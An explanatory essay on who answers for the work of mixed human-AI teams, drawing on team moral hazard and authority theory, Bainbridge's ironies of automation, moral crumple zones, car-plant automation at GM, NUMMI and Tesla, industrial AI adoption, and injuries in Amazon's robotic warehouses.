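# Who answers for the work of mixed human-AI teams: accountability, interfaces and the limits of adding automation

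## Why shared work makes it hard to say who answers

A mixed human-AI team consists of people and AI systems or robots whose combined output outsiders judge as one piece of work. For example, a radiologist and an image-reading program produce one diagnosis, and a programmer and a coding agent produce one software release. When the work fails, employers, courts and newspapers look for a person to answer for it, and the person they choose may have had little power to prevent the failure.

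Researchers use the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams and found five distinct kinds. In one study they cite, a person and a face-recognition system control who may enter a building. In another, two people and an AI carry out an aerial photography mission. A finding about one kind of team may not hold for another. Whether an AI system should be called a teammate at all is a separate dispute.

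In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagines an office elevator whose software learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a good deal of money is lost. Who answers for this depends on which of three things we are asking about.

Responsibility means having caused an outcome or having had the duty to prevent it. By this definition, the manufacturer and the manager who chose the system are both partly responsible for the wait. Accountability means having to explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. The building manager is accountable to her tenants, who can complain or move out, even if she did not know what the software would do that morning. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer punishment, and it may fall on neither the manufacturer nor the manager. Matthias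 mentioned that under German law, perhaps nobody would be liable.

### Joint output and individual effort

The difficulty is older than AI. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analysed groups whose members share what they produce, but where nobody can observe how hard each member works. In economics, moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when someone else bears part of the cost.

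Suppose two partners split their income evenly. One of them could bring in another $100 by working an extra hour, and she values the effort and lost leisure at $70. The partnership as a whole would gain $30, but her own share would be only $50, so she goes home. With four partners, her share would be $25, and she would have even more reason to leave early.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's paper, gives the general argument. Let x be the team's output, aᵢ the effort of member i, vᵢ(aᵢ) the cost of that effort to the member, and sᵢ(x) the member's pay. The team does best when each member works until one more unit of effort adds as much to output as it costs, or ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ). But a member who considers only his own pay stops where sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ). The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning that each member receives the whole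 of each extra dollar of output. This is impossible with two or more members, because their pay has to add up to the output.

That short version covers only pay rules without sudden jumps. Border's full proof also covers rules with jumps, and its central step bears on blame. If output falls and nobody knows who slacked, the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each member from slacking. Those cuts add up to more than the lost output, so a team that shares out exactly what it earns cannot make them.

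Holmström's remedy is to bring in an outsider. Each member receives an agreed sum if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short, and the outsider keeps whatever the members do not get. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) calls this party a "budget-breaker" and gives a venture capitalist as an example. The scheme depends on a tight link between effort and result. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that so harsh a penalty no longer works where luck also affects output. The scheme is a bad fit for mixed teams because some of the variation in their output comes from software that nobody on the team wrote.

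A better approach is to look for evidence of what each person did. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), sets out the informativeness principle: an additional signal is worth putting into a contract if and only if it reveals something more about what the agent did. In his example of burglary insurance, a break-in is some evidence that the owner took too few precautions, so the owner should pay a fixed deductible. If precautions do not affect how much a burglar takes, the size of the loss adds no evidence, and the insurer should cover the rest, however large.

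The same reasoning applies to someone who reviews an AI system's output. An error that he missed is some evidence that he did not look. Whether the error cost a thousand dollars or a million usually adds no further evidence, yet the larger loss draws more attention to him. A record of which items he opened, and for how long, would be more informative. A comparison with colleagues who reviewed similar output would also be more informative, because it distinguishes a careless reviewer from a bad batch. However, Holmström warned that ranking people who work together can damage their cooperation.

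### Formal and real authority

Who answers for shared work depends on who had the power to decide as well as on effort. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows much less about the matter than he does, and their aims are not too far apart, she will do better to approve his proposal, because an alternative she picked blindly might be worse. He then has real authority, even though she formally approves the decision.

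In their model, both parties put effort into finding out which projects are good. The superior's gain from informing herself is (1 − αe)B, where B is what her own favourite project would bring her, e is the probability that the subordinate has found out which projects are good, and α is the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. If B is $100 and α is 0.9, her gain is $55 when the subordinate is well informed half the time, and $19 when he is well informed nine times in ten. A superior with a more capable subordinate therefore makes less effort to inform herself and ends up knowing less, even if neither of them is lazy or dishonest.

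Aghion and Tirole list circumstances that move real authority down to subordinates, including overload, urgency and having several superiors. They mention that external members of a thesis jury usually have no choice but to accept the thesis if they wait until it is finished to get involved. A person who sees an AI system's work only when asked to approve it is in much the same position.

In the model, the superior's loss of control has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects fewer reversals shows more initiative. The parallel fails here, because a program does not draft more diligently when its reviewer stops overruling it. An employer who lets approval become a formality therefore saves only the reviewer's time.

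### A member who cannot be paid, fired or sued

An AI system has no wages to dock, no job to lose and no assets to seize. A company can switch it off or cancel the contract, but the loss then falls on the supplier. Every incentive therefore has to work through the people who trained the system, those who bought it and set it up, and those who check its output.

This makes Holmström's problem easier in one way. A team of one person and one program has only one member who responds to pay, so the employer could in principle give that person all of every gain and charge him for all of every loss, though few people would sign such a contract. Holmström explains in his lecture that pay based on an imperfect measure of performance exposes a cautious employee to risk, and the employer ends up compensating him for bearing it. When much of the risk comes from the software, the employer will normally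 keep most of it, and the reviewer will bear only a small part of the cost of his mistakes.

Suppose a check costs the reviewer $10 in time and effort, 5% of items contain errors, each error costs $1,000, and a check catches 80% of them. The average saving from a check is 0.05 × $1,000 × 0.8 = $40, so checking is worthwhile for the firm. It is worthwhile for the reviewer only if he bears more than a quarter of the loss, because only then does his share of the $40 exceed $10. His share can include a lost bonus or a damaged reputation as well as money out of his pocket, but if half of all missed errors never come to light, even those consequences count for half as much.

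If the AI system improves until errors occur in only 1% of items, a check saves $8 on average but still costs $10, so it is not worth making even for a reviewer who bears the entire loss.

| Error rate | Average saving per check | Share of the loss at which checking starts to pay the reviewer | Errors per 1,000 items that get through if he bears the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | 25% | 10 (he checks) |
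| 2% | $16 | 62.5% | 4 (he checks) |
| 1.2% | $9.60 | above 100% | 12 (he does not check) |
| 1% | $8 | above 100% | 10 (he does not check) |

When the system's error rate falls from 2% to 1.2%, the number of errors that reach the customer triples (last column), because the checking stops. Total costs still fall, from $14,000 per thousand items to $12,000, so a firm that bears all of them has no reason to object, though customers who bear some of the harm might. The reviewer also has reason to object if the firm keeps his signature on each item as a formality, since he stays accountable for errors that, on these numbers, nobody wanted to pay him to find.

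The example assumes a fixed 80% catch rate, which is generous. Research on automation gives good reason to expect that people notice errors less reliably when errors are rare. If so, each check is worth less, and checking stops being worthwhile sooner.

### Dividing the tasks

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines. Engineers long relied on the Fitts list, which assigns each side the tasks it does best. They also distinguish levels of automation. A scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, summarised in Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats the level of automation as a distribution of responsibilities within the team, one that can shift during the work. By that definition, whoever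 sets the level of automation also decides, perhaps without noticing, who will be able to prevent which failures.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how dividing work between people and machines goes wrong. Drawing on process plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge argues that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and usually come down to watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

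Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may work like a novice again. Yet she has to step in when something unusual is wrong, which takes more skill than ordinary running. She also needs to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that operators on manual control might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The best-known case is Air France Flight 447 in 2009, whose autopilot disconnected in mid-flight.

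Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called the monitoring task impossible, because the company installed the computer for doing the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as they occur and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

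She proposed remedies and did not conclude that automation was a mistake. Where a process is simple and cheap to stop, she recommended that it shut itself down. Elsewhere she suggested a period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is too late to recover. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her sense of "irony", a solution that enlarges the problem, to other standard remedies in human factors, such as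 training and procedures.

Bainbridge also saw that the Fitts list assigns tasks one at a time, without considering how person and computer will work together or how the person will stay competent and motivated. The resulting failures are integration problems, in which every part may meet its specification while the whole system fails. Four decades later, a National Academies committee convened for the US Air Force Research Laboratory reached a similar judgment about AI. It concluded that people often struggle to oversee AI systems, partly because of human limits such as poor vigilance and misplaced trust, and partly because the design shows too little of what the system is doing or gives the overseer too little to do.

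Vague roles also make it harder to say who answers for the work. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews existing studies from medicine, journalism, defence and other fields. It traces many later failures to the first division of labour, where an ambiguous design leaves people unsure who has the power to decide. The paper draws its account of how one problem leads to the next from these studies and presents it as a model for future research to test.

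### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Philosophers approached the subject through the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control. Matthias took this to require that a person know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. Ordinary machines fit the principle well. The maker explains in the manual how the device will behave, which transfers control to the user. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

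Matthias argued that learning machines upset this arrangement. The programmer of a neural network does not write its behaviour line by line and cannot inspect the network to find out what it has learned. If the system goes on learning in use, its behaviour also depends on surroundings the programmer never saw, and some errors are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error. The operator, in turn, cannot supervise a machine that has information she lacks, or one that controls sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building faster than she can follow. So the elevator's manufacturer could not have predicted the half-hour wait, the building manager could not have prevented it, and blaming either would be unjust. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which no person seems to have had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame for a harm.

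The size of the gap depends on which decision one examines. The manufacturer chose to sell an elevator that would sometimes strand people, even though it did not choose to strand the executive. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the maker might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning, but he thought this was a different point, partly because no safer system might be available. His critics can fairly reply that it is often the point that matters, since a person can be at fault for releasing an unpredictable machine without being able to predict what it will do. A later chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily produce a gap, and that any gap need not be a problem. As Matthias observed, societies already live with accidents that are nobody's fault and spread the cost through insurance and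 taxes.

Elish, an anthropologist of technology, found that blame seldom stays unassigned after an accident. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb it, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls an operator in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and the reactor's cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers reported human error. The operators did shut off the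 pumps, but they were acting on false information from an interface someone else had designed, at a plant whose managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had entered the commands, but the press reported a computer error and the lawsuits went to the manufacturer. Elish offers two reasons. First, the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software fault. Second, the technicians could not see the malfunction, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. If she is right, operators are more exposed to blame when an interface raises an alarm without giving them the means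 to respond than when it shows them nothing. Her evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and their coverage, mostly in the American press, so it establishes that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones are easy to confuse, because when nobody is clearly at fault, it is easy to blame the operator, who is close at hand. In a responsibility gap nobody can fairly be blamed, whereas in a moral crumple zone the wrong person is blamed, often when others could fairly be, as the managers and designers could at Three Mile Island. An insurance fund could compensate the stranded executive without finding anyone at fault. It would not have helped the Three Mile Island operators, who needed an investigation into what their instruments had shown them and who had decided to run the plant that way.

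## Car factories where more robots did not raise productivity

Bainbridge warned that engineers who automate one task at a time overlook how the tasks fit together. Car assembly provides a large-scale test of her argument. In the 1980s General Motors (GM) tried to catch up with its Japanese rivals by buying robots, while a plant owned jointly by GM and Toyota tried to do so mainly by reorganising the work. Researchers later compared hours and defects at dozens of plants around the world.

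### GM's robots and the Fremont plant

In 1982, two years after losing $763 million, GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan. According to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, a visit to a Toyota factory had convinced chief executive Roger Smith that GM had to automate to compete, and the plan called for 4,000 robots. Tuck School of Business' *Why Smart Executives Fail* puts the cost of his whole strategy at nearly $45 billion. GM's market share fell from 48% to 36% during his tenure, though robots were only one of its problems.

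GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985 and cost $500 million. It had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles, according to *GM's Plants*, a University of Texas project page that draws on press reports of the time. Another page from the same project describes robots that smashed cars, fitted the wrong equipment and sprayed paint everywhere. The monitoring computers produced more data than the workers could read in time to adjust the robots. The useful readings were buried among the others, unlike at Three Mile Island, where the operators had lacked a crucial reading.

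Meanwhile, GM had closed its plant in Fremont, California, where unexcused absence often ran above 20% and a union official described labour relations as "war". Toyota reopened it in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). Toyota designed the cars and ran the factory, while GM provided the building and sold half the cars. Adler (1996), in *Teams at NUMMI*, reports that over 95% of the assembly workers hired by late 1985 had worked at the old plant. By 1986, with comparable equipment, NUMMI was almost twice as productive as the old plant in its best years, and 40% more productive than the average plant of the "Big Three" (GM, Ford and Chrysler). This improvement is hard to explain if the workers were to blame for the old plant's record.

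John Krafcik, a researcher at MIT who had worked at NUMMI, compared it with a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. He counted the hours of all employees, including managers, but only for tasks that all the plants performed, and he adjusted for the size of the car and its optional equipment. The defects are those that buyers reported and that an assembly plant could have caused. Womack, Jones and Roos (1990), in *The Machine That Changed the World*, give the results for 1987:

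| | Framingham (GM) | NUMMI (GM and Toyota) | Takaoka (Toyota) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly hours per car | 31 | 19 | 16 |
| Defects per 100 cars | 135 | 45 | 45 |
| Stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 days | 2 hours |

Comparing NUMMI with Framingham makes NUMMI look especially good, because Framingham was the worst American-owned plant in the later, larger survey. American-owned plants in North America averaged 24.9 hours per car in 1989. The table is also not evidence against robots themselves, since Takaoka had many more welding and painting robots than Framingham.

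GM's own engineers compared its new plant in Fairfax, Kansas, with a Ford plant near Atlanta that built a similar car, to find out why the GM plant was so much less productive. Womack and colleagues report that GM traced 41% of the gap to the design of the car. GM's front bumper, for example, had 100 parts, compared with ten in Ford's. Most of the rest came from the way the plants organised their work. The GM plant was much more automated than Ford's, but the engineers concluded that automation explained none of the gap.

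### How a faster robot can slow down a line

Suppose an assembly line has ten stations, with no stock of unfinished cars between them. Each station takes a minute per car and works 99% of the time. The line moves only when all ten are working, which happens 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time, so it produces about 54 cars an hour. If the line employs 100 people, each car takes 1.84 hours of labour.

The company now installs a robot at one station. The robot does its task in half a minute and replaces four workers, but it needs a technician and is broken or waiting for adjustment 10% of the time. Its speed does not increase output, because the other nine stations still need a minute, and each breakdown stops the whole line. The line now runs 0.90 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 82% of the time and produces about 49 cars an hour with 97 people, or 1.97 hours of labour per car. To reduce labour per car, the robot would have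 to save more than nine workers after counting its technicians.

Womack and colleagues concluded that badly organised high-tech plants added about as many technical and service workers as they removed from the line. They also found that breakdowns in complex machinery cut the time these plants spent producing cars.

Robots that repeat a fixed movement also can't adjust for variation in parts. A person can nudge a slightly warped panel into place or set it aside, but the robot will weld it on crooked. The next worker then has to struggle with a door that doesn't fit or pass the problem on.

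A traditional mass production plant keeps buffers, which are stocks of parts and unfinished cars that let the line continue when something stops. Buffers cost money and hide mistakes. If 60 car bodies are waiting between the welding robot and the next person who could spot a crooked bracket, the robot will make about 60 more before anyone notices. By the end of the line, other parts and upholstery may cover the fault. At one German luxury car plant, a third of all assembly labour took place in the rework area. Software teams that use AI agents can meet a similar bottleneck when faster coding leaves more code waiting for review.

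### The right to stop the line

Toyota removed most of the buffers and gave workers the means to deal with the problems this exposed. Every worker at Takaoka could pull a cord to stop the line. At GM, only senior managers could stop the line for reasons other than safety, although it often stopped anyway because machines failed or parts did not arrive. After a defect at Takaoka, employees asked "why" repeatedly until they found the original cause, so that the defect would not recur. As a result, the line there hardly ever stopped.

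In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the cord gives formal authority to the person who has the information. At Framingham, an assembler who saw a bad weld could not stop the line to have it fixed, and the managers who could were not there to see it.

NUMMI copied this system. Adler describes teams of five to seven workers, each with a leader who also belonged to the union. The leader filled in for absent members and helped anyone who fell behind. Members could learn one another's jobs because NUMMI had only three job classifications, while Big Three plants often had over 80 for production workers alone. When someone pulled the cord, lights on an overhead board showed where the problem was. Workers also timed and wrote down their own work methods, a task that American plants usually gave to engineers.

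The right to stop the line was weaker in practice than on paper. Under pressure to meet production targets, NUMMI's group leaders, the first level of management, sometimes restarted the line immediately by pulling the cord again and left the cause for later. Womack and colleagues also saw practice differ from the rules at other plants. Several GM showcase plants had new contracts that provided for teams, but little teamwork and low morale. Ford's plants had kept a job-control contract from 1938, but workers ignored its details and helped one another because they trusted their managers and thought cooperation would protect their jobs.

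NUMMI's workers also worked harder. The old Fremont plant set tasks to occupy an experienced worker for 45 seconds of every minute, and 35 was not uncommon. At NUMMI the norm was about 57, or 27% to 63% more work per minute, so the faster pace could account for a good part of the plant's near-doubling of productivity. Two union critics of the team system called it "management by stress" in a book excerpted in Against the Current (1989). After a spike in injuries, the state safety agency issued two serious citations in 1994, and NUMMI made job rotation compulsory. Most workers nevertheless seemed content. In the plant's own surveys, the share satisfied with their job and environment rose from 65% in 1985 to 90% in 1991. Injuries and pace are also issues in Amazon's warehouses, where robots bring the work to people.

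### What the assembly plant study found

Three plants cannot show whether robots or work practices made the difference. The International Assembly Plant Study, which grew out of Krafcik's comparison, surveyed 70 plants in 1989 and 1990. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, analysed the 62 that made ordinary rather than luxury cars. They measured automation as the percentage of direct production steps that machines performed. They also scored each plant's organisation from mass production to "lean" production, meaning small buffers together with teams, job rotation, training and pay linked to performance. Dividing the plants at the average of each score gave four groups:

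| | Mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Below-average automation | 41 hours, 104 defects | 35 hours, 73 defects |
| Above-average automation | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

(Hours are per car and defects per 100 cars.)

The more automated plants needed fewer hours in both columns, so the study does not show that robots were useless. MacDuffie and Krafcik argued that a plant needs lean production to use a high level of automation effectively. If the two are complementary in the economic sense, meaning that having one increases the benefit of the other, automation should save more hours in lean plants than in mass production plants. It does save slightly more, 13 hours (35 − 22) against 11 (41 − 30). For defects, the difference is negligible (24 against 25). Very few plants combined lean production with low automation, so even the small difference in hours is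 uncertain.

Other results fit their argument better. The correlation between automation and hours per car was stronger in lean plants (−0.79) than in mass production plants (−0.56). The six plants with above-average productivity but below-average quality had automated 32% of their steps, close to the 36% at the six best plants in the world. But they averaged only 35 on the organisation score, where 100 is fully lean, compared with 82 for the best six. Moderate automation seems to have helped almost any plant, while further gains depended on how people worked.

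MacDuffie (1995), in *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance*, then tested whether the practices reinforce one another. He grouped them into three bundles: team-based work, personnel policies such as training and performance pay, and small buffers. He reports that the combinations predicted productivity and quality better than the bundles did separately. This makes sense, since a cord is of little use to a worker who has not learned to recognise a fault. The finding concerns combinations of practices, however, and is only indirect evidence about robots.

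Hours per car also leave out the price of the machines. A company that spends $500 million on a plant and saves a few hours per car improves its score in the study even if it never earns the money back, so the figures are biased in favor of automation.

### Objections to the comparison

NUMMI differed from the old Fremont plant in more than its teams. It built a Toyota car, its senior managers all came from Toyota, and its workers had been through the closure of their plant and knew it could happen again. Worker selection is a weaker explanation for NUMMI's results, because few applicants failed the three days of interviews and tests. The change of managers is harder to rule out. Nobody tried the Toyota system at Fremont under the old managers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the system from the effect of the people who ran it.

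The design of the car also affects productivity, as GM's bumper showed. In *The International Assembly Plant Study*, MacDuffie and Pil acknowledge that they could adjust for ease of manufacture in welding and painting but not in final assembly, where most of the manual work is. They used the age of the design as a rough substitute, assuming that newer cars are easier to build.

Some critics argued that the use of teams was just a stand-in for being a Japanese plant, and that the study's results reflected cheap capital or a national work ethic. MacDuffie and Pil replied that American and European plants had used teams for more than a decade, and that plants within Japan ranged from 13.2 hours per car at the best to 25.9 at the worst.

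In *Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study*, MacDuffie and Pil report that by the study's second round, American-owned plants in North America had cut their average from 24.9 hours in 1989 to 21.7 in 1993–94, while plants in Japan had barely improved. The American plants did not improve by adopting teams. Adler puts the share of Big Three workers in teams at 10% in 1989 and 6% in 1993, though he cautions that the fall may be due to chance. MacDuffie and Pil thought many of the gains came from streamlining traditional methods. Lean production was therefore one way to raise a factory's productivity, and probably the best one then known, but companies could improve a good deal without its most visible features.

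### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla repeated part of GM's experiment in 2018, in the same Fremont building that had housed NUMMI. The company wanted to automate most of the production of the Model 3, its mass-market electric car. It aimed to make 2,500 cars a week in the first quarter of 2018, but in April it was making a little over 2,000, according to Fortune (2018).

When a CBS interviewer asked whether the robots had slowed production, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said they had. He gave the example of a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts", which the company had removed because it did not work. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*, reports that Musk was turning back to human workers and called the excessive automation "my mistake". Musk, who had chosen the level of automation, thus took the blame for it. At GM, workers bore many of the consequences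 of uncompetitive plants. Workers at its Framingham plant had gone through half a dozen layoffs since 1979, and the plant closed for good in 1989.

A month before Musk's admission, Max Warburton, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, had warned that Volkswagen and GM had already tried to automate final assembly and failed, Business Standard reported. Robots had long done well at welding and painting, but final assembly involves thousands of different parts, many of them soft or awkwardly placed, so a robot can stop the line in many more ways.

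Still, Musk's account is a manager's explanation of missed targets, and problems other than robots can also delay a new car. Tesla did not give up on automation either. Morris (2018), in *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated*, notes that Tesla's executives told investors that less automation would raise profit margins, just after a shareholder letter had reaffirmed automation as a pillar of the company's plans. GM also continues to add robots. It recently installed about 50 robot arms to help attach components at its Factory Zero plant in Detroit while 1,300 workers remained laid off, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers*.

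### AI and the productivity J-curve

Factories that adopt AI seem to go through a similar period of disruption. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. In 2021, 22.8% of them used AI, such as cameras that detect defects or software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance. The survey predates the spread of chatbots and AI agents. Plants that managed production in a structured way were more likely to use AI, but plants that were already productive were not.

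A companion paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found signs of a "productivity J-curve", in which productivity falls after a company adopts a new technology and later rises above its starting point. The early loss comes from rearranging everything else to suit the technology. The paper measures this loss in three ways, using an index of how much AI a plant or firm uses. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely users differ.

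A simple comparison of plants in 2021 found that those with one standard deviation more AI were 1.33% less productive, after adjusting for size, capital, management practices and other technology. In a second dataset, which followed about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017, the productivity loss was around 2%. This analysis compared each firm with itself over time, so permanent differences between firms cannot explain the result.

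The third estimate is a loss of 44%. To get it, the researchers used whether a plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle, which they expected to influence whether the plant used AI without otherwise affecting its productivity. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on that expertise, about 3% of the sample, and the researchers do not regard it as typical.

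The 44% estimate also calls for caution because it rests on a small difference in AI use. Plants that did not report the obstacle used only about 0.08 standard deviations more AI than plants that did, and the productivity gap between the two groups was only about 5%. Scaling that gap up roughly twelve times gives the loss of 44% per standard deviation, but it also scales up any small difference between the groups that has nothing to do with AI. Several checks by the researchers supported their result, but the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

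Some firms recover. Among firms that used AI in 2017 and survived to 2021, heavier users grew faster in sales, employment and output per worker. This comparison excludes any firm that failed partly because of AI. Younger firms did better than older ones, and firms that aimed to enter new markets lost less at first. Plants that make a few products in a continuous flow also had a smaller dip, probably because steady production gives the software more regular data to learn from.

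The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, and McElheran and colleagues trace roughly half of them to changes in management practices. As these plants adopted AI, they dropped established practices, especially having ordinary employees review performance figures and making everyone aware of production targets. Across the whole sample, AI use also increased the stock of unfinished goods between stations and reduced the number of workers. The older plants were giving up much of what NUMMI had used to find faults early while installing systems that people would need to check for faults.

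## Amazon's warehouses: robots set the pace and people carry the injuries

NUMMI's workers wrote down their own work methods and could stop the line. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, software measures each worker's speed, and robots keep bringing items even if the worker wants a pause. Amazon had more than 750,000 mobile robots when it published its safety figures for 2022.

The most detailed public account of the work is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP), which Bernie Sanders then chaired. Low robots, similar to robot vacuum cleaners, carry tall shelving units to a workstation. A worker called a picker reads a screen, finds the right item on the shelves and puts it in a bin that goes to the packers. At some stations, a timer counts the seconds since the last scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or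 less between scans, including time spent stretching, using the toilet or waiting for a machine fault to clear.

In a traditional warehouse, pickers walk between fixed shelves. Amazon expected them to handle about 100 items an hour, compared with up to 400 at robotic sites, according to an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, summarised by Carrier Management (2020). If reaching for an item, scanning it and putting it down takes six seconds, a picker spends 10 minutes of each hour on these movements at the lower rate and 40 minutes at the higher one. At the lower rate, she spends most of the remaining time walking, which is tiring but rests her arms and back. The robots made the higher rate possible, and Amazon decided how much of the saved time to use for extra picks.

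### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran's *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025) found that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The data cover more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. An injury counted as severe if the employee missed work, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). Non-severe injuries, such as strains, often led to lighter duties but no days off.

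A 2023 version of the paper by Burtch and colleagues lists "difference-in-differences-in-differences" among its keywords. Simply comparing robotic and traditional centres would mix the effect of robots with the effects of their other differences. A difference-in-differences study compares how much each group changes, which removes any fixed gap between them. The third difference adds another contrast, such as busy versus ordinary periods. Non-severe injuries at the robotic centres rose especially sharply around Prime Day and the winter holidays, which suggests that pace was part of the cause.

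The two percentages don't show whether robots made the warehouses safer overall. If a traditional centre has 100 injuries a year, half of them severe, the study's figures imply 30 severe injuries and about 89 less serious ones at a robotic centre, or 119 in all. The total falls only if severe injuries make up more than about two-thirds of injuries at the traditional centre.

Whether an injury counts as lost-time (requiring days off work) or light-duty also depends partly on the employer. A company that offers light duty more readily will report fewer lost-time injuries, even if its workers are hurt just as often and as badly. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, shows that Amazon's lost-time injuries more than halved between 2020 and 2024 while its light-duty injuries rose.

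Simpler comparisons of robotic and traditional sites contradict one another. Engadget reported Reveal's results, OnLabor those of the union coalition, and GeekWire those of Amazon, which did not give the number of sites in each group:

| Comparison | Injuries counted | Rate at robotic sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal, 2016–2019 | "Serious" | 50% higher |
| Union coalition, 2019 | "Serious" | 54% higher |
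| Amazon, 2022 | All that needed more than first aid | 15% lower |
| Amazon, 2022 | Those with days off work | 18% lower |

Amazon's critics often count light-duty injuries as serious, as a letter in the Senate HELP Committee's published documents does, so their "serious" category includes many injuries that Burtch and colleagues called non-severe. A raw comparison of centres with and without robots may also partly reflect the size of the items people lift, because Amazon uses robots at centres for small items, while other centres handle large ones.

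### Amazon and other warehouses

US employers must report work injuries that need more than first aid. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses had 6.54 such injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023, compared with 4.8 for all US warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses of at least 1,000 employees, which averaged 5.4. The committee objected that only 40% of Amazon's warehouses are that large, and that Amazon ran 168 of the 255 warehouses in this group, so the company was mostly comparing itself with its own warehouses. Amazon replied that the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average.

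Among the large warehouses that Amazon prefers as a comparison group, it accounted for 79% of employment but 86% of injuries, according to a report by workers' groups that The Nation (2024) described. The other operators had the remaining 21% of workers and 14% of injuries, so Amazon's injury rate was about 1.6 times theirs. Warehouse size does not explain the gap. Amazon does better in parcel delivery, where it gives its 2023 rate as 6.3 against an industry average of 9.7.

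Amazon also points out that its US injury rate fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023. But 2019 was a bad year, when the warehouse injury rate was 24% higher than in 2017. From 2017 to 2023, the warehouse rate fell by only about 10%. The improvement has continued since. Amazon reports that its global rate fell by 14% in 2025 and was 43% lower than in 2019.

In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon argued that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as deliveries became faster. But Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers, so delivery times are weak evidence of how fast a picker has to move.

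### Whether the pace causes the injuries

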